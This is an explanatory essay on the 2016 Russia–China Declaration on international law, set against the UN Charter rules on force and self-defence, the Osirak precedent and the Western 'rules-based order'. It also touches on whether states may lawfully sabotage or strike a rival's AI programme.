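# The 2016 Russia–China Declaration on International Law and the Critique of the "Rules-Based Order"

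## What the UN Charter says about force, and what "rules-based order" means

The Declaration on the Promotion of International Law is a ten-paragraph statement of which international rules bind states, signed in Beijing on 25 June 2016 by the foreign ministers of China and Russia, Wang Yi and Sergey Lavrov. The two governments expanded on it in a longer declaration of May 2025 and two joint statements of May 2026. They hold that international law comes from the United Nations Charter and the consent of states, not from the "rules-based order" that Western governments invoke. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence as well, because since 2025 some Western strategists have discussed sabotaging or even bombing a rival's effort to build advanced AI. Russian and Chinese officials have rarely, if ever, applied their position to an attack of that kind, so its implications there are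 mostly inferred.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

The 1945 UN Charter binds every member state. Article 2(4) prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Force here means armed force. According to a 2026 commentary in The National, an Emirati newspaper, the term excludes economic pressure, sanctions and propaganda, and the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) applies the ban whatever means a state uses. A cyber operation can therefore count as force if it causes death or destruction similar to that caused by a bomb.

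States may lawfully use force on two grounds. One is authorisation by the UN's fifteen-member Security Council. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications (Article 41), or authorise military action if it judges those measures inadequate (Article 42). Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can veto the use of force against itself, because Article 27 requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. The Council therefore could not authorise a strike on a data centre in China, Russia or the United States if that state vetoed it.

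The other ground is self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

An armed attack is graver than a mere use of force, and most lawyers hold that only an armed attack permits self-defence. In *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, one state's intelligence service hacks another's power grid and leaves many households dark for days, but nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. *Scenario 03* treats it as doubtful that this is a use of force and very unlikely that it is an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice measures by scale and effects. The victim therefore may not respond with armed force.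 It can go to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but that aim to make the wrongdoer comply. A minority view, reflected in the US Defense Department's law of war manual, would allow self-defence against any illegal use of force, though the response must still be necessary and proportionate.

### Why states argue about each other's excuses

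Besides treaties, states make law through custom. A customary rule forms only when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Lawyers at CCDCOE apply this test to attacks on power stations, telephone networks and similar infrastructure. They conclude that these attacks have become very common but are not lawful for that reason, and that no special prohibition has formed because victims have so seldom condemned them as breaches of a specific rule.

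This is why governments put so much effort into publicly contesting each other's justifications. A doubtful claim does not become law just because no one protests. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, makes this point in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. He writes that silence, or a polite expression of "understanding", is not evidence of legal conviction. He adds that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, which ranks above ordinary rules, so a new exception would need the acceptance of at least the overwhelming majority of states. Even so, *The choice before us* (Dugard, 2023), an editorial by a former member of the UN's International Law Commission, observes that states will cite earlier illegal conduct as a licence for their own. A government that protests is trying to keep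 such conduct from becoming a respectable precedent for other states.

### Self-defence before the blow lands

Lawyers have disagreed for decades about the words "if an armed attack occurs". The strict reading is that a state may use force only once an attack has begun. The International Court of Justice leaned toward this reading in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and has never expressly endorsed a wider one.

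Anticipatory self-defence is the use of force against an attack that has not begun but is imminent. The classic standard comes from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under it, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Gill finds broad agreement that a state may use force if it has clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future.

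Preventive self-defence does not require that condition. A state attacks now because it expects that doing so later will be harder, even though the danger may be years away. Most international lawyers regard this as "legally untenable", according to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as reported by Middle East Eye.

Most of the argument is about how broadly to interpret "imminent". Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, defends a fairly generous test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). A surprise attack with nuclear or biological weapons may give no warning, so a state that must wait until the last minute may get no chance to act. Schmitt would instead ask whether the adversary has the capability to attack and has committed itself to doing so, and whether this is the victim's last opportunity to defend itself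 effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis without a Council resolution. In applying the test to Iran's nuclear programme, however, Schmitt makes a considerable concession, as he is willing to count a capability that the adversary will probably acquire soon. Gill objects to the broadest interpretations because, once the timing of the attack no longer matters, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war.

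### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had almost finished building near Baghdad. Five days later Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid before the UN Security Council as self-defence under Article 51. He said that Iraq was preparing a threat of "nuclear obliteration", that Israel's diplomacy had failed, and that the reactor might have gone critical in less than a month. Israel had left two smaller Iraqi reactors alone because they were already running and bombing them could have released radiation.

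Blum also quoted jurists, including Humphrey Waldock, who had said in 1952 that it would be a travesty to make a defending state wait for the first and perhaps fatal blow. But Waldock was speaking of an assailant about to strike, whereas Iraq had no bomb and Osirak was not yet working. Blum was in effect using an argument for anticipatory self-defence to justify a preventive strike.

Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, had spoken before Blum. He pointed out that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had found nothing out of order. He asked for mandatory sanctions on Israel. Tunisia's minister, Béji Caïd Essebsi, focused on the precedent, asking who would be next if one state could override the independence of others by citing its own security needs.

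The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter", told Israel to refrain from any repetition, and held that Iraq had a claim to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. Paragraph 4 recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states to set up programmes of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, consistent with the aim of preventing nuclear proliferation. The UN Security Council voting record shows fifteen votes in favour, including those of China, the Soviet Union and the United States, and none against.

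It is hard to find a better precedent against preventive strikes than this resolution, though it has gaps. The Council quoted Article 2(4) but did not mention Article 51, so it never explained which condition of self-defence Israel had failed to meet. Members also gave weight to Iraq's clean record with inspectors. A state building something dangerous in a field that largely lacks inspectors, such as AI, would have a weaker claim under paragraph 4 than Iraq did. When Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, there was little public outcry. Gill attributes this to secrecy on both sides and sees no new right to destroy weapons programmes in either episode.

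### Non-intervention

Many hostile acts involve no force. The main rule for these is non-intervention, which an act violates if it is coercive and bears on a matter the target state is free to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In the power-grid case, the lawyers at CCDCOE say the outcome depends on the purpose of the blackout. If the hackers' government wanted to force its neighbour to change how it polices an ethnic minority, the blackout was an unlawful intervention, even if the neighbour never gave in. If nobody can establish such a purpose, the case is much harder. States also disagree on whether the blackout would breach a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace.

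The rule that states must not intervene in each other's domestic affairs comes from customary law. Readers often look for it in Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, but that article protects matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" from intervention by the organisation, not by other states. The best-known statement of the rule is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1970 to spell out the Charter's basic principles, including the ban on force, non-intervention and sovereign equality. The declaration is not binding in itself, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. *International law as a legal order* nevertheless places it among the Assembly resolutions that work as quasi-codifications, meaning that states cite it as a record of law they already accept.

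The 2016 Declaration relies on that text and on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They overlap heavily with the Charter. But "non-interference", read literally, covers interference that involves no coercion, so it is broader than the legal rule and more useful to a government that dislikes foreign criticism.

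### The "rules-based order"

The Western phrase "rules-based order" is newer than the institutions it describes. A study on The Forge, an Australian defence website, traces its regular use to the 1990s, with Canada's 1995 foreign policy statement as an early official example. Britain adopted it in its 2008 National Security Strategy, and the United States did so in its own strategy in 2010. In Australia the phrase was first used to criticise the government. In 2003 Kevin Rudd, then in opposition, accused the government of having junked the rules-based order by joining the invasion of Iraq. Australia's 2016 Defence White Paper used the term 56 times. According to the study, American and Australian writers treat it as more or less the same thing as the "liberal international order", which is associated with democracy promotion and US leadership, and this limits its appeal elsewhere.

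For a long time nobody in government defined the "rules-based order". Germany did so on 6 November 2019, when Michael Roth, a foreign office minister, answered a question in parliament. He said that "international law" is a legal term and "rules-based order" a political one. The order, he said, covers binding law as well as non-binding norms, standards and rules of conduct, informal groups of allies, and the procedures of various international forums. In 2021 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, gave a similarly broad account, adding the standards of the World Trade Organization and other standard-setting bodies.

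Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer who discusses Roth's answer in *Foundations and Functions of International Law*, thinks the mixture does harm because governments use the two terms interchangeably and so give the impression that non-binding rules apply to states that never agreed to them. He asks who makes the rules if consent is unnecessary. His question is close to Lavrov's complaint that the West makes up the rules to suit itself, though Talmon does not go that far.

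Dugard goes further than Talmon and suggests a motive. The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, for instance, which makes it awkward to accuse China of breaking that treaty in the South China Sea. It also holds contested views on force, including on pre-emptive strikes, which may be easier to defend under loose "rules" than under strict law. This is plausible, but it is an inference from American conduct, and Dugard concedes that European leaders mostly treat the two terms as synonyms. Moreover, Western governments usually justify a particular use of force under the Charter rather than the "rules-based order", so rejecting that phrase does not answer their arguments. The United States and Britain cited Council resolutions for the invasion of Iraq, and Israel cited Article 51 for Osirak.

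Some Western leaders have themselves given up on the rules-based order. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rebuilding the Ship of Theseus* (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying early in 2026 that it "no longer exists", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as urging others to stop invoking it as though it still worked as advertised.

A norm can belong to the "rules-based order" without being law, as one on cyber operations does. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that a state should not, contrary to its obligations under international law, knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. The Council of the EU's *Declaration by the High Representative on behalf of the EU* (2019), on respect for the "rules-based order in cyberspace", called on states to apply existing international law and also to adhere to the experts' norms. But the experts'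 task was to propose voluntary norms, and they wrote "should" rather than "shall". As the lawyers at CCDCOE read it, the reference to existing obligations means that an attack on infrastructure is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' reports by consensus, as a text on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan notes, but this did not make the norm binding. A government that blacks out a foreign city by cyber means has plainly flouted the "rules-based order in cyberspace", but to show that it has broken the law, the victim must still prove a use of force, a coercive intervention or some other breach.

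## 1996 to 2016: How the Declaration came about and what it says

Russia and China had been issuing joint statements about world order for twenty years before their 2016 Declaration on international law. In April 1996 their presidents, Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin, announced a strategic partnership in Beijing and described a world that was becoming multipolar, with several centres of power instead of one or two. On 23 April 1997, in Moscow, they signed a Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World and the Establishment of a New International Order. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, co-signed the covering letter, which the UN issued as *Letter dated 15 May 1997* (1997). He later signed the 2016 Declaration as foreign minister.

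Russia and China had already taken much of their later position in 1997. Yeltsin and Jiang wanted the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence to be the "fundamental norm" between states, and they wrote that no country should "seek hegemony, engage in power politics or monopolize international affairs". The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West* took this as a clear reference to the United States, although a senior official told the newspaper that it did not mean confronting Washington "in every instance". The presidents also objected to the enlargement of military blocs, at a time when NATO was preparing to admit former Soviet allies. They held that peacekeeping required both a Security Council decision and the consent of the countries concerned. They asked the Council to limit the damage from its own sanctions, but did not mention sanctions that states impose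 alone, which Russia and China object to today.

Vladimir Putin and Hu Jintao dealt more directly with international law in a statement of 1 July 2005, which their ambassadors sent to the UN under a *Letter dated 15 July 2005* (2005). They wrote that the UN must be the centre for "elaborating and implementing the basic norms of international law", that states should avoid unilateral acts, and that nobody should impose a political model on a sovereign state from outside. In a sentence that bears directly on preventive strikes, they said governments should tackle the spread of weapons of mass destruction within international law, through "political, diplomatic and international cooperation". The 2016 Declaration does not repeat this sentence. A *Joint Statement of The People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2008) on major international issues later named the 1997 and 2005 texts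 as its basis.

Three Western interventions turned these general principles into a shared grievance: the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the Libyan air campaign of 2011. The Council had authorised the Libyan campaign to protect civilians, but Moscow and Beijing accused NATO of using it to overthrow the government.

Two days before the 2016 signing, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that the declaration set out a common approach to a number of international problems for the first time, according to TASS's *Russia and China to sign declaration on higher role of international law*. This overstated the declaration's novelty, since the presidents had already set out common positions in the texts they signed in 1997 and 2005. The 2016 declaration differed in making claims about what the law already was, while the earlier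 texts described the order the two governments wanted, with law as one part of it.

### Why June 2016

By then both governments needed legal arguments. Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the United States and the European Union had responded with sanctions. That October, Putin raised the role of international law in world affairs at the Valdai discussion club in Sochi, and Xi Jinping did so at a Communist Party plenum. Ethics & International Affairs (2014) noted that some people found such talk hypocritical at best after Crimea and with China pressing its claims in nearby seas.

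China's difficulty was more immediate. In 2013 the Philippines had begun an arbitration against it over the South China Sea under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part and said in advance that it would treat any ruling as void. The tribunal ruled against China's maritime claims on 12 July 2016, seventeen days after the ministers signed the Declaration in Beijing. The ministers were therefore preparing for a ruling that China had good reason to fear, although Marchuk's *Powerful States and International Law* treats the Declaration as a response to the award.

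The UN's record of the *Letter dated 8 July 2016* (2016), with which the two countries submitted the Declaration, gives 12 July as the date of issue. That date is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because diplomats do not control when the UN's document service finishes its work, and the two countries also submitted a companion statement on strategic stability, signed on the same day in June, under a letter dated 8 July. The date of the letter is more suggestive, since the tribunal had by then announced when it would rule.

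The chief legal advisers of the foreign ministries of all five permanent Council members had also met in Nanjing on 16 and 17 June, with China's Xu Hong in the chair and Roman Kolodkin representing Russia. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2016 Consultation among Director-Generals of the Departments of Treaty and Law* (2016), they discussed force against terrorists and the right of self-defence, extraterritorial jurisdiction, state immunity, the law of the sea, cyberspace, the International Law Commission and the International Criminal Court. The 2016 Declaration, issued a week later, mentions terrorism, extraterritorial jurisdiction, immunity and the law of the sea but leaves out self-defence, cyberspace, the Commission and the Court, and the omission of self-defence seems deliberate.

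### Who makes the law and who interprets it

The English text on the Chinese foreign ministry's website, *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016), begins with the ministers declaring "full commitment" to the principles in the UN Charter and the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. They say they are "also guided by" the Five Principles. The different wording suggests they knew the Five Principles have less legal standing.

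The rest of paragraph 1 is mostly political language. "Win-win cooperation" and the "community of shared future" are Chinese catchphrases, as Ekman, Saari and Secrieru of the EU Institute for Security Studies point out in *Stand by Me!* (2020), while the later complaint about double standards is typically Russian. Skordas takes this language more seriously in *Authoritarian Global Governance* (2021) and interprets the placement of a Chinese policy formula beside the Charter as a sign of which way the two governments wanted the law to develop.

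Paragraph 2 is the most ambitious part of the text. The ministers write that states have a right to take part in the "making of, interpreting and applying international law on an equal footing". Ingrid Brunk, an American professor of international law, thinks this line is aimed at norms that some states accept and others do not (*China, Russia, and International Law*, published on the national security law site Lawfare in 2016). Examples include a right to democracy and the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. On this reading, Western states may not create or change international law without everyone else.

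This is orthodox as a statement about customary law. The Charter is founded on sovereign equality, and a customary rule needs general acceptance. The ministers may be going further with the word "interpreting". Every government first interprets the law for itself, but its interpretation does not bind other states, and a court's interpretation prevails if the government has accepted that court's jurisdiction. It would be a new doctrine if an "equal footing" allowed a state to put its own interpretation above that of a tribunal it had agreed to. The ministers do not claim this, though China acted in roughly that way three weeks later.

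Paragraph 2 can also be used to argue against preventive strikes, although Russia and China did not apply it to them. If a few Western governments argued that self-defence now covers attacks on dangerous technology still years from completion, Russia and China could reply, much as Gill does, that a handful of like-minded states cannot widen an exception to the ban on force.

The same paragraph obliges states to apply the law "in a coherent and consistent manner", which is an awkward standard for Russia. As Ekman and colleagues recall, in 2008 Russia opposed Kosovo's independence but recognised two regions that had broken away from Georgia.

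### Force

The Declaration addresses the use of force in a single sentence in paragraph 3, which reaffirms the ban on threatening or using force "in violation of" the UN Charter and therefore condemns "unilateral military interventions". The ban restates Article 2(4). The condemnation is aimed at Western interventions without Security Council approval, but "unilateral" is not a Charter term and the Declaration does not define it. Read literally, the phrase might exclude an invasion by a coalition and include military action by a state defending itself alone.

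Russia and China do not count an intervention by invitation as "unilateral", even if only one foreign state carries it out. In a joint statement of July 2017 (treaty database of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), they praised the Russian air force's operation in Syria because the legitimate Syrian government had requested it. Most lawyers accept that a government may invite foreign troops, but they disagree about whether it may still do so after losing control of much of its country.

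The words "in violation of" raise a harder problem. A state that bombs a foreign laboratory and claims self-defence under Article 51 denies that it has violated the Charter. Paragraph 3 condemns unlawful force without saying which force is unlawful, so a government that wanted to dispute that claim would have to rely on the Charter itself and on precedents such as the Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak raid.

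Paragraph 7, on terrorism, is similar. The ministers call for "collective action in full accordance with international law", a principle nobody disputes. The paragraph names no country, but the circumstances suggest that its most likely target was the American-led air campaign in Syria, which did not have the Syrian government's consent.

### Non-intervention, regime change and laws that reach abroad

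Paragraph 4 begins with accepted law. The ministers support non-intervention in the internal or external affairs of states, and condemn interference "with the aim of forging change of legitimate governments". Forcible regime change is a clear violation of this principle, and the Friendly Relations Declaration already forbids helping to overthrow another state's regime by violence. Brunk connects the passage with Libya and with Chinese and Russian doubts about humanitarian intervention. Brunk also notes that the word "legitimate" leaves open who decides which governments are entitled to this protection. Russia had already disputed the legitimacy of the Ukrainian authorities who took over in 2014.

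The ministers condemn "any interference" of this kind. As with "non-interference" in the Five Principles, the interference need not be coercive, so it could include funding for opposition groups or hostile broadcasting. A state that attacked a rival's AI program, for example by sabotaging a data centre, would usually want to slow the rival's research rather than change its government. The general words in paragraph 4 on "internal or external affairs" might cover such sabotage, but the specific example of regime change would not.

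The ministers also say that a state violates non-intervention when it applies its own law abroad in a way "not in conformity with international law". Brunk links this to the treaties that Western powers forced on Qing China, under which foreigners in China lived under their own countries' laws. Russia and China had a more recent grievance too. In a general statement issued the same day, which Xinhua published as *中华人民共和国和俄罗斯联邦联合声明* (2016) ("Joint Statement"), Putin and Xi complained that sanctions enforced outside a state's own territory hurt third countries and international trade. That description fits American penalties on foreign banks and companies much better than anything from the nineteenth century.

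Lawyers normally assess extraterritorial laws under the rules of jurisdiction, which require a state to have a sufficient link to the conduct it regulates. Calling such laws intervention extends the law, but only slightly, because the ministers condemn only those that are already unlawful on some other ground. They repeated the formula in the statement of July 2017.

### Courts and the sea

The fifth paragraph, the longest, is about the peaceful settlement of disputes, and nearly every clause fits the Philippine case. The Declaration says that states should use the means "that they have agreed upon". It adds that diplomacy may be a prerequisite for other mechanisms, a point China used to argue that Manila had gone to arbitration too soon. It also says that states must not undermine these mechanisms by "abusive practices", and China considered the arbitration itself an abuse.

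Lawyers accept that international jurisdiction rests on consent, as paragraph 5 says, but a state can consent in advance. By joining the Law of the Sea Convention, China had accepted compulsory procedures for many kinds of dispute, with exceptions for subjects such as maritime boundaries. The Convention lets the tribunal decide whether claims fall under those exceptions, and the tribunal held that it could hear most of the Philippine case. Paragraph 5 is therefore a doubtful defence of China's refusal, because it works only if the objecting state may decide for itself what it once agreed to.

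Paragraph 9 returns to the subject less directly. The ministers stress the importance of the Convention and want states to apply it consistently, without harming the "rights and legitimate interests" of its parties or the integrity of its legal regime. Brunk reads this as criticism of the United States, which treats parts of the Convention as customary law while staying outside it, and Marchuk reads it as a rejection of the tribunal. The wording supports both readings, and the drafters may well have chosen it for that reason. Read literally, it calls only for compliance with a treaty. Putin and Xi were blunter in their general statement of the same day. They said that the parties to maritime disputes should resolve them by negotiation, and they opposed "internationalisation" and outside interference.

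Russia soon had reason to invoke paragraph 5 too. Within a year, Ukraine started a law-of-the-sea arbitration against it and sued it at the International Court of Justice under conventions on terrorist financing and racial discrimination. Marchuk describes these cases as weaker states' "lawfare" against stronger ones. The insistence on consent also limits the legal options of any country that suffers an attack. If a foreign state destroyed a Chinese data centre, China could take that state to court only if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction over that kind of dispute. The two states would probably argue in the Security Council and in public instead, where nobody gives a binding judgment on the law.

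### Sanctions and immunity

In paragraph 6 the ministers say that good faith rules out double standards and the imposition of one state's will on another, and they give "unilateral sanctions" as an example. The main target was clearly the American and European sanctions then in force against Russia over Ukraine. The ministers add that sanctions beyond those of the UN Security Council can defeat the purpose of the Council's measures, an objection that fitted the cases of Iran and North Korea.

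The Declaration, which the ministers signed, is more careful about sanctions than Putin and Xi's general political statement. In paragraph 6 the ministers object to coercive measures "not based on international law", which leaves room for some that are. Putin and Xi said flatly that unilateral sanctions going beyond what the Security Council has agreed do not conform to international law. That is not the accepted view, because a state is normally free to stop trading with another unless a treaty prevents it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of non-intervention. A sanction that breaches a treaty may still be lawful as a countermeasure.

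Under the stricter view, only the Council can impose sanctions. Ekman and colleagues point out that nobody could then lawfully sanction China or Russia, because both can veto. They add that the two countries use economic pressure themselves, disguised as sudden problems with sanitary standards or export paperwork, and have openly broken Council sanctions on North Korea that they had helped to pass or let through.

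The presidents accepted that the Council could restrict a state's technology. They said that North Korea could exercise its sovereign right to peaceful nuclear energy and space exploration only if it fully met the Council's demands. They also welcomed the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which the Council had endorsed. Both governments therefore accepted conditions on what a sovereign state may build, but they reject other states setting those conditions by themselves. Although neither president was thinking of AI, this precedent would matter more to a proposal for international limits on advanced AI than the 2016 Declaration's general praise of sovereignty.

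In paragraph 8, the Declaration asserts that states must at all times honour their obligations on the immunity of other states, their property and their officials. This is uncontroversial as a restatement of the law because it refers only to existing obligations, but lawyers disagree about how far those obligations go. Under the absolute view, a state's courts may not hear any case against a foreign state, while the restrictive view, which most Western countries follow, allows cases about the foreign state's commercial dealings.

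Brunk thought the paragraph leaned toward the absolute view, and noted that China had signed but not ratified a UN convention that takes the restrictive one. Brunk's forecast was wrong about China, which passed a law in 2023 allowing its courts to hear commercial claims against foreign states. Brunk also expected both countries to resist exceptions for officials accused of human rights abuses, and that prediction has more support. Marchuk likewise reports that China disapproves of national courts setting aside officials' immunity to try them for international crimes. These rules protect a state from foreign courts and do not address whether another state may bomb its property.

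### What the ministers left out

The 2016 Declaration does not use the phrase "rules-based order". It refers twice to an international order "based on international law", in paragraph 7 and in paragraph 10, where the ministers promise further cooperation. The ministers did not contrast this order with a "rules-based" one in 2016. They may still have meant the wording as a rebuke to the Western phrase, which is how readers who know the later dispute will take it.

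They do not mention self-defence either, though their own legal advisers had discussed it in Nanjing a week earlier. There are at least two possible reasons. The two states may have disagreed about it. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the “Great Powers” and International Law* (2025) says that the United States, Russia and China often differ over the scope of self-defence, and a short joint text is a poor place to settle such a question. They may also have found it convenient to leave the subject out, since a state that expects to use force may prefer not to define its limits. The public record does not show which reason counted for more. The 2016 text does not answer the most important legal argument for a preventive strike, that it is self-defence against a growing danger.

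The Declaration also leaves out human rights. Hu and Putin had declared in 2005 that "human rights are universal", though they tied the protection of those rights to national traditions and non-interference. Balboni and Danisi (2020), in *Reframing Human Rights in Russia and China*, call the omission in 2016 "striking". They take it as a criticism of the way Western states use international law to strengthen individual rights, and they warn against concluding that the two countries oppose human rights as such. The general political statement that Putin and Xi issued the same day supports this warning. It has a separate passage on human rights, in which they called for equal attention to civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights and to development, and objected to the use of rights as a pretext for interference.

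The 2016 Declaration also leaves out self-determination, although the ministers endorse the Friendly Relations Declaration in their first sentence, and that text treats the self-determination of peoples as a basic principle. Leaving it out was easiest because the two governments had opposite needs. Russia had invoked self-determination for Crimea and for the Georgian regions, while China faces separatist movements of its own and had joined Russia in 2005 in condemning any action aimed at "splitting up sovereign States". More surprisingly, the words "territorial integrity" do not appear either, although both the 1997 and the 2005 texts spell them out. The 2016 text includes the principle only indirectly, by referring to the Five Principles without listing them. China had abstained in the Council on Crimea, and the ministers may have avoided the words to prevent an argument between the two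 sides, though this is a guess based on the drafting.

The ministers also left out cyberspace, another subject from Nanjing. This gap looks serious if the concern is sabotage of an AI program, but the presidents filled part of it on the same day. In their general statement, they said that the Charter principles of non-use of force, respect for sovereignty and basic human rights, and non-interference also apply in the information space. They also opposed using networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs. A Chinese or Russian lawyer objecting to a cyberattack on a data centre would do better to quote this passage than anything in the Declaration's ten paragraphs.

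### A political text with a UN number

The 2016 Declaration is not a treaty and has no clause on ratification or entry into force. The ministers "reiterate", "share the view", "reaffirm" and "condemn", but they resolve only to cooperate further. A government that acted against the text would not break international law for that reason alone, though it might well be breaking the UN Charter.

The UN circulated the three-page letter and its annex as a document of both the General Assembly (A/70/982) and the Security Council (S/2016/600). Member states can have their statements distributed this way without either body approving or voting on them. Circulation puts a position on record, where other governments can find and quote it.

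Legally, the Declaration is chiefly evidence of *opinio juris*, since it shows what two permanent members of the Security Council say they consider binding. Their objection can help prevent a new rule from forming, particularly if they keep repeating it. They repeated it in the statement of July 2017 and in a joint statement by their foreign ministers in March 2021, which, as Skordas notes, incorporated the 2016 Declaration by reference. The ministers reiterated it in the 2025 Declaration.

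The text is weaker as legal argument. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, published it on Lawfare on 7 July as *Text of Russia-China Joint Declaration on Promotion and Principles of International Law* (2016) and remarked that it has no footnotes or legal citations. The ministers do not even cite Article 103, under which a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under its other treaties. Entin and Entina (2016), who write sympathetically about Russia's position, base the Charter's primacy on that article. Article 103 provides a good argument against a treaty that conflicts with the Charter, but it does not help against a government that claims to be acting under the Charter and reads Article 51 more broadly.

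### First reactions, and whether the text was only defensive

In *Russia and China to Sign Joint Declaration on Principles of International Law* (2016), posted on 24 June before the text was out, Anderson took the announcement as a sign that liberal internationalism was in retreat and that states would increasingly invoke international law as "a resource for sovereignty". He suspected that the declaration would allude to Kosovo, Libya and Syria, or perhaps name them. The ministers did not name any third country. After reading the text, Anderson judged that it was partly a justification of what Russia and China were doing in Ukraine and the South China Sea and partly a case against the United States, NATO and other Western countries.

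Lauri Mälksoo, an Estonian scholar of Russian approaches to international law, published an analysis on the blog EJIL:Talk on 15 July. Its title described Russia and China as challenging Western hegemony in the interpretation of international law. In Marchuk's summary, Mälksoo saw a joint effort to rebut a Western vision of law rooted in human rights and the democratic legitimacy of governments, which the two states presented as a departure from "the original purpose of the UN Charter". On this account, the dispute is about who decides what the Charter means, which is why paragraph 2 is central to the text.

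A summary by the American Society of International Law quotes an analysis that called the Declaration "a defensive political document", meant to counter criticism that Russia and China had ignored and violated international law, particularly over Crimea and the South China Sea.

There are good reasons for this view. The ministers signed the declaration just before an award that China expected to reject, and paragraphs 5, 6 and 9 read like arguments in pending disputes. That October, China's delegate Li Yongsheng discussed both the declaration and the award in a speech on the rule of law (2016) to the General Assembly's legal committee. He called the declaration an important attempt to uphold international law with other countries, complained of states that twist and abuse treaties, and ended by declaring the award invalid and without binding force.

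But the charge explains the timing better than the content. Respect for sovereignty, the primacy of the UN and the objection to unilateral action all go back to 1997 or 2005, long before Crimea or the Philippine case. The complaints about regime change and extraterritorial laws are attacks on Western practice that Moscow and Beijing could have made without the sanctions or the arbitration. Ekman and colleagues describe two countries that were no longer content to take norms from others and meant to set and interpret them. Russia and China also repeated these points in later statements, after the award had faded from the news, which points to a longer-term purpose.

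The declaration also does little to defend Russia's conduct. Russia had invoked self-determination to justify annexing Crimea and, as Marchuk recalls, the responsibility to protect to justify its 2008 war in Georgia. Drafters who cared only about defending Russian conduct would have included at least one of these arguments, but the ministers included neither. They condemned unilateral military interventions without listing any exception, two years after Russian troops had taken Crimea.

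## 2017 to 2021: Lavrov's case against the "rules-based order"

Lavrov criticised American conduct before he criticised the phrase "rules-based order". At the UN General Assembly in September 2018 he attacked governments that put "self-serving unilateral approaches" above UN decisions and called the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement "belligerent revisionism", according to UNRIC's *Russia’s Lavrov denounces from UN podium West’s ‘brute force’ pursuit of domination*. At a Moscow news conference on 16 January 2019, he attacked the phrase itself, saying that the West was trying to replace universal norms of law with a "rules-based order", a term "recently coined to camouflage a striving to invent rules". Canada, however, had already used the term in 1995. Vylegzhanin, Nefedov and colleagues' *The Concept “Rules-Based Order” in International Legal Discourses* (2021) reports that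 Lavrov gave European businesspeople a milder account in October 2020, saying that the phrase had entered official language three or four years earlier, when Western diplomats presented it as a synonym for international law that offered "some fresh language".

Lavrov set out the argument at length in a September 2019 article, abridged in The Jordan Times as *World at a crossroads and a system of international relations* (2019), and in a speech to the General Assembly a week later. He published a second article, on law, rights and rules, in the newspaper Kommersant and the journal Russia in Global Affairs on 28 June 2021, as TASS reported. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had met in Geneva twelve days earlier, and Lavrov was annoyed that American officials then threatened new pressure unless Moscow accepted certain "rules of the road" within months. He returned to the subject at the General Assembly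 that September, ending his speech by proposing a hashtag, #UNCharterIsOurRules. By October, Russia's delegation to the OSCE (2021), Europe's main security forum, was calling this a campaign.

In these texts, Lavrov claims that the rules have no stated content, that a few governments make them, that they change from case to case, and that their purpose is to replace the UN Charter. He usually presents these claims together, but they need different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

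### Rules without content

Lavrov made the first claim most sharply in an article of June 2021. He wrote that the "beauty" of Western rules is that "they lack any specific content". In his account, a Western government can accuse someone of breaking the rules without offering evidence, and then claim a right to punish them.

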